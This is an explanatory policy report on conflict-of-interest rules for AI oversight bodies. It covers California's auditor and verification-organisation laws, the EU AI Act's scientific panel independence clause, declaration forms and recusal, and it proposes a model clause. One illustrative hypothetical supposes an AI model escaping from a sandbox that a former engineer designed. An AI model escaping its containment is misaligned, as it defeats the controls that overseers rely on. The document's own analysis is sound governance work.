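Companies would have held two of the seven seats, or 29 per cent, which is just within ANSI's limit for safety standards. But companies that only deployed AI also qualified, so both seats could have gone to people who had never built a frontier model. The draft also didn't bar the academic from holding shares in an AI company or relying on its grants, so three of the seven members could have had ties to AI companies. California's general ethics laws for public officials might have covered some of this.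 With only one academic seat, the commission would have lost its only safety researcher whenever that person had to withdraw.

A commission can be unbalanced in who appoints it as well as in who sits on it. The governor would have chosen five of the seven members. Encode, an AI policy group, asked for the legislature to make some of the appointments, and McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one member each. He also agreed to replace the accountancy board's president with a practising accountant with experience auditing AI and other technology.

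The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly Committee's staff took the objection seriously and suggested that working groups draft individual standards for the commission to consider.

Legislators instead dropped the commission, on 24 August according to the Business Software Alliance's letter. The final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, has no commission and no reserved seats. GovOps designates IVOs and writes the criteria for them.

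### What the enacted law does

The law combines all three models. Officials make the decisions, and GovOps must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop its criteria. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which is a form of balance, but the law doesn't limit the companies' share of the membership. The groups advise without a formal vote, and GovOps reports their findings to the legislature.

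For the IVOs themselves, the law leans towards exclusion. GovOps must consider whether an applicant is controlled by the companies it assesses or depends on them for its operations or management. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from a company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each IVO must also disclose every year any changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

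Even when payment cannot depend on results, auditors still have an incentive to please the client, as they did under Gujarat's old system. California's developers have even more freedom than Gujarat's plants had, because the law does not require them to have an audit at all. A strict IVO might find that nobody hires it.

Dropping the commission also shifted the question of company influence to existing standards. GovOps has to consider those from standards organisations, auditors and AI companies. If it adopts the work of SC 42 or a similar committee, company engineers with no formal role in the state's process may already have helped write the criteria.

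A second law, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, requires auditors who check whether AI systems' internal controls comply with state law to join a public register and meet independence tests. According to Mondaq, IVO status is an optional tier above registration.

### Objections and replies

The Business Software Alliance welcomed the end of the commission but still opposed the bill. The alliance said a state scheme for IVOs was premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed outside checks or what an audit should examine.

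The Assembly Committee's analysis, written before that letter, contains a fairly strong answer. It quotes other trade groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditors lacked professional standards and rules of conduct. The committee concluded that this lack was the main obstacle to requiring audits. The state could never begin if it needed qualified auditors before it could require audits, but had to require audits before it could qualify auditors. The analysis is hardly neutral, since Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee and wrote the companion law, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

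The Alliance's complaint about competence is harder to dismiss. The bill, it pointed out, required no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law will ensure that IVOs have appropriate expertise and credible methods. The text leaves most of that to GovOps, so nobody can judge the claim until the agency publishes its criteria. Requiring long experience would create another problem, because the auditors with the most experience of frontier models have usually gained it by working for the companies that make them.

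The Alliance also worried that audits would become compulsory in practice. Under the law, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm, though not conclusive, so a company might buy one mainly to protect itself in court. The Alliance wanted the law to say that not having an audit could not by itself prove fault. That would ease the pressure to buy audits, but also leave fewer clients for auditors known for being strict.

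The Alliance instead proposed risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan's reply to that general approach, that industry cannot be expected to "grade its own homework". Internal assessments help find faults early, but they cannot replace an outside check on whether the company has been candid.

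TechNet also objected to the earlier draft because Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar schemes, and a developer might face conflicting standards in each state. The enacted law partly addresses this by directing GovOps to align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable. The Business Software Alliance considered that too weak because GovOps could still depart from those standards.

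### The timetable and the November recommendations

Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September, nine days after the two laws. The order brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. In it, he also asked experts to recommend stronger measures by 16 November.

Mondaq gives the date for the auditor register as 1 May 2027 in its main text and 1 December 2027 in its list of deadlines. The later date is probably right, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the order sets 1 December for the register and 1 May for the IVO criteria.

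| Date | What is due | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect | SB 813 |
| 1 May 2027 | GovOps publishes its requirements and criteria for IVOs (the law itself allowed until 1 January 2028) | Executive order |
| 1 December 2027 | GovOps opens the register of AI auditors | Executive order |
| 1 January 2029 | Unregistered auditors may no longer offer or carry out the audits the law covers | AB 1405 |

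GovOps produced the recommendations on time in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and mentions that Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter. Such biographical details are a simple form of disclosure, but they don't show whether an expert still owns shares in a former employer.

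The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, carry out the assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. An IVO would therefore design a test and also apply it to a company. A tie to that company could do harm at either stage. For example, the IVO might leave out a test that the company's model was likely to fail.

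The most important proposal for conflicts of interest is to have officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a report proposes that the state consider this. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they keep getting work. Bauer-Kahan had made a similar point about evaluators' contracts in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

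The Gujarat reform included assignment of auditors by officials, payment from a central fund and repeat checks. If California adopts only assignment by officials, companies could still pressure auditors over fees. In its June 2026 policy proposals, which the Assembly Committee quotes, Anthropic suggested funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund so that they need not depend on any one developer.

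The recommendations need legislation to become binding, and lawmakers can propose new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but in the statement CalMatters quotes, he does not mention how auditors should be chosen.

### Matching the model to the job

A body can choose its model by asking what its work does to a single company.

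A body that judges named companies, or advises the authority that does, should exclude people with ties to those companies. If it may have to deal with any large developer at short notice, like the Scientific Panel, it has good reason to bar people with ties to any of them from membership. A body that has a large pool of reviewers and assesses one company at a time can instead exclude reviewers only from cases where they have a conflict, and so lose less expertise.

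If the body writes criteria for a whole industry, balanced membership is usually better. Companies should hold no more than about a third of the seats, and the voting threshold should not let them block decisions on their own. The body should also pay members who have no employer to cover their time. If the body only collects views for officials who can check them, disclosure is enough.

When one body has several jobs, its conflict-of-interest rules should depend on the job. An engineer at an AI developer, for example, could help draft California's standard for containing AI agents, as long as she has no say in which auditor the state assigns to her employer.

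If exclusion leaves too few competent people, the body should first try hearing experts with company ties as witnesses, or paying to train independent ones. If it still has to admit experts with ties as voting members, they should be a minority and stay out of any decision about a company they have ties to.

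## Writing the exclusion rule

A rule that excludes people with company ties must specify whose ties count, which companies and kinds of tie it covers, how far back it applies, the amount above which a tie counts, and whether a tie keeps a person off the body or only out of certain decisions. The table gives an example of strict and lenient wording for each choice.

| Choice | Strict wording | Lenient wording |
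|---|---|---|
| Whose ties | "the member, a close relative or the member's employer" | "the member" |
| Which companies | "any provider of AI systems or models" | "a company under review" |
| Which ties | "any financial, professional or other interest" | "employment or paid consultancy" |
| How far back | "now or in the past five years" | "at present" |
| What amount | "of any value" | "worth more than 10,000 euros a year" |
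| What the tie prevents | "may not be appointed" | "may not take part in the matter" |

Nobody should adopt either column in full. The strict column would exclude a historian of technology because her university's engineering department took a company's grant four years ago, while the lenient one would let someone with a million euros of a company's shares vote on that company, because owning shares is neither employment nor consultancy. The choices also affect one another. For instance, a rule that covers every provider catches many more trivial ties, so exemptions matter more.

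### Whose ties count

A rule that covers only a candidate's own ties lets through someone whose husband runs safety testing at an AI company. Extending it to the ties of every relative shuts people out because of relatives' jobs and investments, which they cannot control and may not know about.

The European Commission's call for applications to the Scientific Panel defines family as spouses, registered partners, parents and children, including a spouse's children. This excludes an unmarried partner who has lived with a member for ten years without registering the relationship, and a sister who founded an AI company. A drafter could close the first gap by adding "or anyone who shares the member's household".

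It is harder to write a rule for the ties of a member's employer. Large universities take money from many companies, so counting all of an employer's ties would exclude many of the academics a panel wants. But ignoring those ties would admit a professor whose whole laboratory depends on one developer's grant, because the university signed the grant agreement. A sensible rule would count company money that pays for the member's own salary, students or equipment, and ignore the rest.

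### Which companies count

The narrowest rule covers only reviewed operators, the companies whose systems or conduct the body is currently assessing. It keeps the most expertise, but it lets a consultant to one developer read another developer's confidential papers. Extending the rule to competitors prevents this if the rule defines "competitor". Otherwise, it may be unclear whether a chip manufacturer that also trains its own models competes with OpenAI. The rule can avoid that dispute by relying on a published list, such as the list of general-purpose models with systemic risk that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish.

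The widest rule covers every provider, and the EU chose it for the Scientific Panel. The panel concentrates on general-purpose models, but "provider" also includes a ten-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications. A professor who advises that firm two days a year has a tie to a provider, even though the panel may never discuss the firm. The wide scope has some purpose, because the panel can also be asked for help by national market surveillance authorities, which supervise many other AI products.

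Even a rule that covers "any provider" can leave out organisations closely tied to one. A grant might come from a developer's charitable foundation, or a consulting contract from its parent company. The drafter should add "or any organisation that controls the provider, or that the provider controls or mainly funds".

### Keeping a list of reviews

A bar limited to reviewed operators requires someone to keep a current list of the companies under review and check it against members' interests, which is harder than it sounds.

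The rule first has to define when a review begins. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, panel members may start work on a qualified alert at any time on their own initiative. If a review counted as open only once officials had registered it, a member with a contract could help shape an alert, or talk colleagues out of one, before the rule applied. A safer rule treats a review as open as soon as any member proposes it in writing.

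Telling a member to stay out of a new matter because of her contract with a certain company also reveals that the company is under review, and she could warn it. The secretariat can avoid this by collecting every member's ties to all the large developers in advance and privately checking them against each new matter. When it does have to tell a member, the notice should remind her that its contents are confidential.

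Reviews also open during members' terms. Under a bar limited to reviewed operators, a consultant to OpenAI could have joined the Scientific Panel legitimately in June 2026 and had a serious conflict by its special meeting on 9 October. The rule should require her to withdraw from the matter at once and stop receiving its papers. She should stay excluded even if the contract ends, because she may still feel loyal to the client or hope for more work later. The rule should also forbid members from accepting new ties to a company while it is under review.

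A rule that excludes researchers with ties to any provider is much easier to administer. This helps a body with few staff, but the body loses some experts.

### Which ties, how old and how large

Employment and paid consultancy are the easiest ties to write into the rule. Shares need a separate mention, since a shareholder may have no contract or contact with the company. The rule should exempt diversified funds, or it will exclude most people with a pension. It should also name advisory roles. In Pham-Kanter's study of FDA committees, sitting on an advisory board only for the sponsor had the strongest association with favourable votes.

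Free access is a more unusual tie and matters a good deal in AI safety. A developer might give a researcher computing credits or let her test a model before its release. A rule about "payments" misses both, yet a researcher whose next paper depends on that access has a reason not to annoy the company. A strict rule would count any free access, valued at what a customer would pay. That rule would also cover someone who joined a programme open to every applicant, so a narrower one might count only access that the company can grant or withdraw as it likes.

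A rule that covers only current ties lets a person resign from a developer on Friday and join the panel on Monday. A five-year look-back period prevents this but excludes people with fairly recent knowledge of frontier models, who are often the people a panel most needs. Some conflicts also last longer than others. A member's hope of another contract from a client may disappear within a year or two, but her stake in her own past work does not, so that stake needs a rule without a time limit.

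The drafter must also specify the date from which the look-back period is counted. Suppose the period is 18 months, and an engineer who left a developer at the start of January 2025 is appointed to a standards body on 1 June 2026. If the rule counts back from her appointment, 17 months after she left, it would exclude her from a discussion that starts at a special meeting on 9 October. She could take part if the rule counted back from the start of the discussion, because 21 months would have passed.

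Finally, the drafters must decide how large a financial tie has to be to disqualify a member. If the rule covers ties "of any value", a conference lunch is enough. A fixed threshold, such as 10,000 euros, is simple, but it allows a contract for 9,900 euros, or two contracts for 6,000 with companies in the same group. Adding together everything a member receives from one group over a year would catch the two smaller contracts. A fixed sum also means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid professor. A threshold based on a share of income would be fairer, but members would have to reveal what they earn.

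### Barring appointment or only participation

A participation bar lets an expert serve on everything except the matters her ties affect. If the body deals mostly with three or four developers, she may have little left to do.

Barring members from taking part can also distort votes. A qualified alert from the full Scientific Panel needs the votes of 31 of its 60 members. If ten had to stay out, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 50, or 62 per cent. If 30 had to stay out, it could never pass. Each absence has the same effect as a vote against the alert, which helps the company concerned. A body that writes its own rules can calculate the majority from only the members who are free to vote, and require a minimum number of them.

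The AI Act combines exclusion with case-by-case management. Article 68(4) requires the AI Office to set up procedures to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, doubts that this can work. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It also warns that companies will succeed in overturning decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial, and cites a pharmaceuticals case in which that happened.

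The legal warning is a good reason to keep people with direct ties off the panel. The argument about indirect influence is harder to turn into a rule. A ban on employees and contractors would not cover a professor whose university receives the company's money. A ban that covered everyone ICCL describes might leave too few experts to run a panel.

### The wording of Article 10(2)

Article 10(2) of the European Commission's implementing regulation is strict about companies and much more lenient about everything else. It requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. An expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" during the term of office, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

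The final clause is ambiguous because "which" could refer to several things. The clause may limit the bar to jobs and contracts that could affect independence, or it may limit only the contracts, so that every job with a provider counts. Because a comma precedes "which", the clause may also limit nothing and just explain why the EU bars these ties. The regulation is equally authentic in all 24 official languages, so a court would compare the versions before choosing a reading.

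The European Commission's call for applications has no such clause. Candidates must not be employed by a provider or in a contractual relationship with one. This requirement also applies earlier, at the time of application. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, applications closed on 14 September 2025, more than eight months before the appointments. A researcher whose consulting contract with a provider ran until December 2025 would have been ineligible in September, even though the contract would have ended before the term began.

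Where the two texts differ, the regulation governs, because it is binding law and a call for applications cannot amend it. The call still has some legal weight, because the regulation requires the Commission to choose experts using the call's selection criteria. The Commission could therefore argue that it was free to be stricter when selecting experts. That argument does not apply to someone already on the panel, because the regulation makes continued membership depend on the conditions in its Article 10.

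The AI Act ranks above both texts. Article 68(2), as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts* (2024), requires experts to be able to demonstrate that they meet its conditions, including independence from any provider, and an implementing regulation cannot weaken that requirement. The words "which could affect" are therefore best read as explaining what independence means, and they do not permit a contract that leaves an expert dependent on a provider.

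The difference matters even for an ordinary software subscription. A researcher who pays for ChatGPT with her own card has a contract with a provider, so the call, read literally, would exclude her. It would not exclude her if her university bought the same subscription, because the contract would be the university's. The literal reading would also exclude anyone who had personally accepted the terms of a major email or office program whose maker provides AI systems. The Commission found 60 people to appoint, so it almost certainly did not apply the sentence that way.

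The researcher's subscription is almost certainly harmless under the regulation, because she pays the public price on standard terms and OpenAI has no practical way to use the contract to reward or punish her opinions. The answer changes if she has personally joined a research programme that gives her free credits and early access, and that the company can end at any time. That contract could affect her independence, even if it never does.

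Article 10(2) has no look-back period, so it does not automatically exclude former employees of a developer. But many people who leave a technology company remain bound by a confidentiality agreement, which is a contractual relationship with a provider. A promise not to criticise the company would be worse. Either could stop a member from telling the panel something it needs to know. A candidate who has left a developer should therefore read her exit agreements before assuming that Article 10(2) no longer applies to her.

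Article 10(2) doesn't mention shares, family members' jobs or grants to an employer. Under the next paragraph of the regulation, members must declare any such interest that could reasonably raise doubts, and officials can then refuse or restrict an appointment. The outright bar is therefore fairly narrow, and much depends on how officials use their discretion.

### The October 2024 draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. Both the draft and the final text allow at most 60 experts. The European Commission's *Draft implementing regulation* (2024) carried a notice that the Commission had neither adopted nor endorsed it. The draft has no legal force and is at most evidence of what the Commission meant by the final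 wording.

The change to the independence condition is less clear. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) claims that the draft required the absence of any conflict of interest, and that the final text requires only independence from providers of general-purpose models. The second claim is wrong because Article 10(2) also covers providers of AI systems. The summary also omits "which could affect" when quoting the article, and mistakes GPAI, which here means general-purpose AI, for the name of an intergovernmental partnership. Its description of the draft may still be correct, but anyone relying on it should check the draft's articles.

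Even if the description is correct, the Commission kept the broader test. The final regulation still requires experts to declare any interest that may compromise their independence, or may reasonably appear to. The consequence of having such an interest would have changed from automatic exclusion to a decision by officials. The Commission could not have removed the requirement of independence from any provider, because the AI Act already contained it when the draft appeared.

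### Rules for auditing organisations

A drafter might borrow wording from recent American rules for AI auditors, but those rules cover a different role. An auditor is usually an organisation hired by the developer it examines, so the rules have to allow a fee from the company under review. A panel's rule should forbid such a fee, because a panel member is an individual who advises a public authority.

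California's AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), says that reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a prohibited interest. Its main independence tests are:

- An auditor may not do an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system or process that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
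- People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while they are taking part.
- The auditor may not assign anyone whom the company employed in the past 12 months in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

The 12-month rule excludes only people who recently worked on the systems being audited. A salesperson who left the developer six months ago could help to audit its containment systems, because she did not work on them. The engineer who built them could help after 13 months, unless another test excluded her. The ban on reviewing one's own work might not exclude her, because it refers to the auditor's work, and if the registered auditor is a firm, a new employee's earlier work for the developer is not obviously the firm's own. The general test would probably exclude her, but only if someone asked whether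 it applied. A drafter can avoid the doubt by writing "work that the auditor, or any person assigned to the audit, has done".

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One would have barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in any role in the previous 12 months. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* describes a version that would have flatly banned any financial interest in the company other than the audit fee, and barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months after an audit. Under the enacted law, an auditor can ask the company for a job as soon as she finishes the audit, so if she already plans to ask, she has a reason to be gentle in her report.

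The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence tests if they follow their own profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. That spares them a second set of rules, but two auditors of the same AI system may work under different independence tests.

Illinois' SB 315 places the duty on the developer. A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

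Because the ban applies in both directions, a developer cannot hire an evaluator that it partly owns. California's general test could also prevent this, but only after someone judged whether the ownership would impair the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the only permitted interest as payment for the service. On that description, an evaluator that also sells consulting to the developer would not qualify. The phrase "financial interest" still needs a definition, since people could disagree about whether it includes free computing credits.

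Anthropic (2026) proposed separate requirements for organisations and individuals. The evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and the individual reviewers should be free of "major conflicts of interest". The second requirement usefully covers a neutral organisation that sends a conflicted employee. But the proposal does not define "major", and its financial test does not expressly cover a developer that has invested in its evaluator. Anthropic also suggests that evaluators certify their independence and disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment, and it mentions cooling-off periods after employment as a possible addition.

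Under the same proposal, a government agency could act against a developer whose evaluator was not "sufficiently disinterested or qualified", so the developer would have its own reason to check the evaluator's ties. Anthropic would be subject to the rules it proposes, so their vaguer terms need particular scrutiny. But it also suggests that highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random in high-stakes cases, which would give it less control over who examines its models.

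### A model clause

The following illustrative clause does not come from any existing law. It is for a review panel that advises an authority on a small number of large developers. Its periods and percentages are examples, and a real body would have to choose its own.

> 1. No one may be a member while employed by a developer, under contract to it or holding its shares or options. "Developer" means a provider of a general-purpose AI model that the authority supervises, and any organisation that controls the provider or that the provider controls or mainly funds.
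> 2. Paragraph 1 does not cover products bought at the public price on standard terms, shares held through a diversified fund, or a duty of confidentiality from past work that leaves the member free to tell the panel about safety problems.
> 3. A member takes no part in a matter about a developer if, in the 24 months before the matter opened, the member had a tie to the developer listed in paragraph 1, or the developer supplied more than a tenth of the budget of the member's research group. The same applies if the member's partner, parent or child now has a tie to the developer listed in paragraph 1.
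> 4. A member takes no part in assessing work they designed, carried out or supervised, however long ago.
> 5. A matter opens when the secretariat registers it or a member proposes it in writing, whichever is earlier. The secretariat then checks every member's declared ties before sending out any papers. Until the matter closes, members may not accept new ties to the developer concerned.
> 6. Members excluded from a matter under this clause do not count towards the votes needed, as long as at least half the panel remains.

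A professor who pays for her own chatbot subscription and whose research group gets a quarter of its budget from one developer can join the panel. Paragraph 2 exempts the subscription, and the grant agreement is with her university. Paragraph 3 bars her from any matter about her funder but lets her judge the funder's rivals, and a decision against a rival could help the company that pays for her students. A stricter body could extend paragraph 3 to matters about competitors, but she would then miss most of the panel's work because there are only a few large developers to discuss.

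Suppose an engineer left a developer 30 months before one of its models escaped from a sandbox she had designed. She still owns shares in the company. Her old job ended too long ago to exclude her under paragraph 3, but paragraph 4 excludes her from the matter because the panel would be assessing her design. If the escape had involved a sandbox built after she left, her past work would not exclude her, and her knowledge of how such systems fail would be useful.

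Her shares, however, keep her off the panel altogether under paragraph 1. She might be willing to sell them but unable to, because shares in a private company often have few buyers and the company may have to approve the sale. A body that badly needed her could give new members six months to sell, and keep them out of every matter about the developer or its competitors in the meantime. After she sold, paragraph 3 would still keep her out of matters about the developer that were already open or opened in the next 24 months.

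## Declaring interests and deciding what to do about them

Officials can apply an exclusion rule only if they know about a candidate's ties, and they learn of most ties from the candidate. All applicants to the EU's Scientific Panel had to submit a declaration of interests, a signed form listing the jobs, funding, shares and other ties that could affect a member's judgement. Under the European Commission's call for applications, answering "yes" without giving details made the form incomplete, and an incomplete form meant rejection.

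Successful applicants also had to update the form before their appointment. In the eight months between the deadline and the appointments, an applicant could have accepted a company's grant or sold her shares.

### The eight headings

| Heading | What the applicant declares | Period or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment, consultancy and legal representation | Jobs, advisory work, unpaid posts and legal work | Past five years |
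| 2. Managing and advisory bodies | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or work on a scientific advisory body with a vote on its output | Past five years |
| 3. Research support | Grants, sponsorship, fellowships and non-monetary support, to the applicant or to the applicant's research entity | Past five years |
| 4. Financial interests | Shares and other stock | Current holdings above 10,000 euros per company, or with at least 5 per cent of the votes |
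| 5. Intellectual property | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current rights, no minimum |
| 6. Public statements and positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or judicial process, and posts that involved representing interests or defending an opinion | Past five years |
| 7. Close family | Relatives' interests that could cast doubt on the applicant's independence | As far as the applicant knows, no minimum |
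| 8. Other relevant information | Anything else that could cast doubt on the applicant's independence | No limit |

Applicants must declare jobs, research support and shares only if the organisation involved has "an interest in the field of activity of the scientific panel". An AI developer clearly has such an interest, and a newspaper suing a developer over training data might too. An applicant who is unsure should declare the tie, since a "yes" does not automatically disqualify anyone.

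Heading 4 has no look-back period. An applicant who sold a million euros' worth of a developer's shares the day before signing could truthfully answer "no", even if she planned to buy them back after her term.

An applicant who uses heading 7 to declare her husband's job at a developer must, by the day she files the form, give him a privacy statement and tell him that the Commission will publish this information if it appoints her.

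Heading 8 covers any interest that doesn't fit under the other seven, such as the recent share sale, an unmarried partner's job at a developer, or talks about a future job.

### Who assesses the form

The AI Office examines the forms and checks them against public information such as publications. These checks can reveal a grant that an applicant acknowledged in a paper but will rarely reveal shares she owns. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, has the continuing job of identifying and managing potential conflicts.

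If officials find no conflict, the applicant is eligible without restrictions. If they find one, they can refuse the appointment or make it with restrictions, for example by excluding the member from certain meetings, from drafting certain opinions, or from discussing or voting on particular items. The guidance gives no test for choosing between restriction and refusal. Officials must tell a refused applicant the outcome of the assessment, but the guidance does not expressly require them to explain it.

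The AI Office is also the main user of the panel's advice. This gives it a reason to be careful, because a conflicted adviser could undermine its cases, but also a reason to be lenient with an expert it badly wants. An assessor from outside the office would have less reason to be lenient.

### Three applicants

Ruth, Pieter and Ines are invented.

Ruth owns 9,000 euros of shares in each of three listed companies that provide AI models. Because heading 4 sets its threshold per company, she can truthfully answer "no", although her shares total 27,000 euros. Someone with only 11,000 euros of shares, all in one provider, would have to answer "yes".

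Whether Ruth's total matters depends on the panel's task. If the panel is considering an alert about one of the three companies, she has 9,000 euros at stake, and a decision against that company might help the other two. If the panel is advising on which models should count as having systemic risk, lenient advice could benefit all three companies, so the whole 27,000 euros is relevant.

Officials will probably learn about Ruth's shares only if she mentions them under heading 8. She should, because the European Commission's implementing regulation sets no minimum for what must be declared. Her answer under heading 4 may not stay true for long, because if one company's share price rose by just over 11 per cent, she would pass the threshold without buying anything.

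Shares in listed companies are easy to sell, so the simplest solution is for Ruth to sell hers before her appointment and update the form. If she refuses, officials could exclude her from matters about the three companies and from advice that affects the whole industry. She might then have so little left to do that it would be better to appoint someone else.

Pieter runs a university laboratory. A provider funded one of his projects through a grant that ended in September 2021, four years before he applied. Because the grant falls within the five-year period, he must declare it under heading 3, with the dates, the company's name and a description. The period is a rough guide to what matters. By October 2026, the grant would be too old to declare under that heading, though its influence on him would hardly have changed since that summer.

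The officials should find out what the grant paid for, how much of his laboratory's budget it supplied, and whether he hopes for another. If the grant paid for a few months of computing time and he has had no contact with the company since, publishing the declaration is enough. But if he used the money to build a benchmark, and the AI Office asks the panel whether to adopt it, he should not help decide, because he would be judging his own work.

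Pieter may find it harder to declare other people's grants. Heading 3 also covers support to "the research entity to which you belong", which the form does not define. It could mean his laboratory, his department or the whole university. He can list his laboratory's grants in an hour, but he may have no access to the university's other contracts. He should therefore state how far he looked, so that officials can ask for more if they need it. For example, he could write, "I checked my department's company funding since September 2020 with its finance office, but not the rest of the university's."

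Ines works for a non-profit that tests AI models, and a provider pays it for some of that work. She has no contract with the provider herself, so the legal bar on employees and contractors does not clearly apply to her. But she might lose her job if the provider stopped hiring the non-profit. This is an institutional conflict, which arises from the ties of a member's employer rather than the member's own ties.

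The form's definitions make Ines's tie easy to miss. Heading 1 covers paid work for a "legal entity", which includes research institutions and other enterprises that get a significant part of their funding from commercial sources. The form defines non-profit organisations separately, as "bodies", and heading 1 mentions bodies only for unpaid posts. If her employer were funded almost entirely by donations, then on a literal reading she would have to declare an unpaid seat on its board but not her salaried job, which the Commission probably did not intend.

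Heading 3 covers the testing fees only if a fee counts as "support". Free access to the provider's models would more clearly count, as non-monetary support. Either way, Ines should declare her job under heading 1, mention the fees under heading 8, and name the provider in the description, because the form has a column for her employer but none for her employer's clients.

Officials then have to judge how much her employer depends on the provider. If the provider supplies 4 per cent of the non-profit's income and Ines's colleagues do the testing, keeping her out of matters about that provider might be enough. If it supplies 60 per cent and Ines leads the tests, there is a good case for refusing her a place on the panel. Even a decision about a rival could help the provider, and the panel will often discuss the kind of testing she sells.

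The AI Office is developing criteria that could help with this judgement. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which the office presented a system for scoring third-party evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including financial and management independence from the provider. The system is meant for organisations that test models, but the AI Office could use the same information to assess panel applicants who work for those organisations.

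Another body might decide all three cases differently. Under UKRI's *Declaration of interests*, a reviewer has a conflict if she owns any shares in a company named in a funding application, or if she belongs to an organisation that is a partner or subcontractor in the project. UKRI can be that strict because it assesses one application at a time and can usually find another reviewer.

### Remedies, from mildest to strictest

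Disclosure suits ties that are unlikely to change a decision, such as Pieter's grant if it paid only for computing time. The member takes a full part in the work, and the public can read about the tie. Given the disclosure experiments, disclosure is a poor remedy for a tie that could sway a vote.

Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a discussion, task or vote because of a conflict of interest. A member who only abstains from voting can still argue for her client, and one who leaves the room but receives the papers can still learn a competitor's secrets. UKRI withholds the assessment papers from conflicted panellists and may ask them to leave during the discussion. If a panellist withdraws, the secretary should record in the minutes when they stopped taking part and left.

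The Scientific Panel's rules of procedure must provide for votes by silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. If the secretariat merely told a recused member not to respond, her silence could count as agreement, so the rules should require that she be listed as not taking part.

Selling shares removes the member's stake in the company's future, as long as she promises not to buy them back during her term.

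Ending a contract stops the payments and the client's power to cancel them, but the researcher may still hope for more work from the client. Ines cannot end the contract herself because it belongs to her employer. She would have to change jobs, or her employer would have to give up the client. An institution that wants its staff to serve on review panels may therefore have to turn down some paid testing.

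An expert who participates without a vote contributes her knowledge but has no say in the decision. The Scientific Panel can arrange this through a thematic hearing, which its chair may request if at least three members want one. The Commission publishes the list of participants and the conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) *Decision on Competing Interest Management* (2025) treats "hearing experts" as a separate category with its own rules.

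Refusal makes sense when milder remedies would leave a serious conflict in place or leave the member too little to do. ICCL has doubts about managing conflicts, so it would presumably refuse people often. But officials can refuse people only over ties they know about, and much of the indirect influence that worries ICCL would never appear on a declaration form.

### Waivers at the FDA

Some bodies make exceptions for experts they need. Federal rules bar FDA committee members from taking part in a meeting if they, a spouse or a child have a financial stake in it. According to the GAO, the FDA can waive this bar if the need for the member's service outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of that service.

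A member without a financial conflict may still seem partial, perhaps because a close friend works for the company. The FDA can then issue an "appearance authorization" if the government's interest in having the member take part outweighs a reasonable person's doubts.

In January 2025, the FDA gave a waiver to a committee member who owned stock worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms that the committee's work could have affected. The meeting was about an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. The FDA judged that it needed the member's expertise and that the interest was not substantial, noting that the two holdings together made up less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside real estate.

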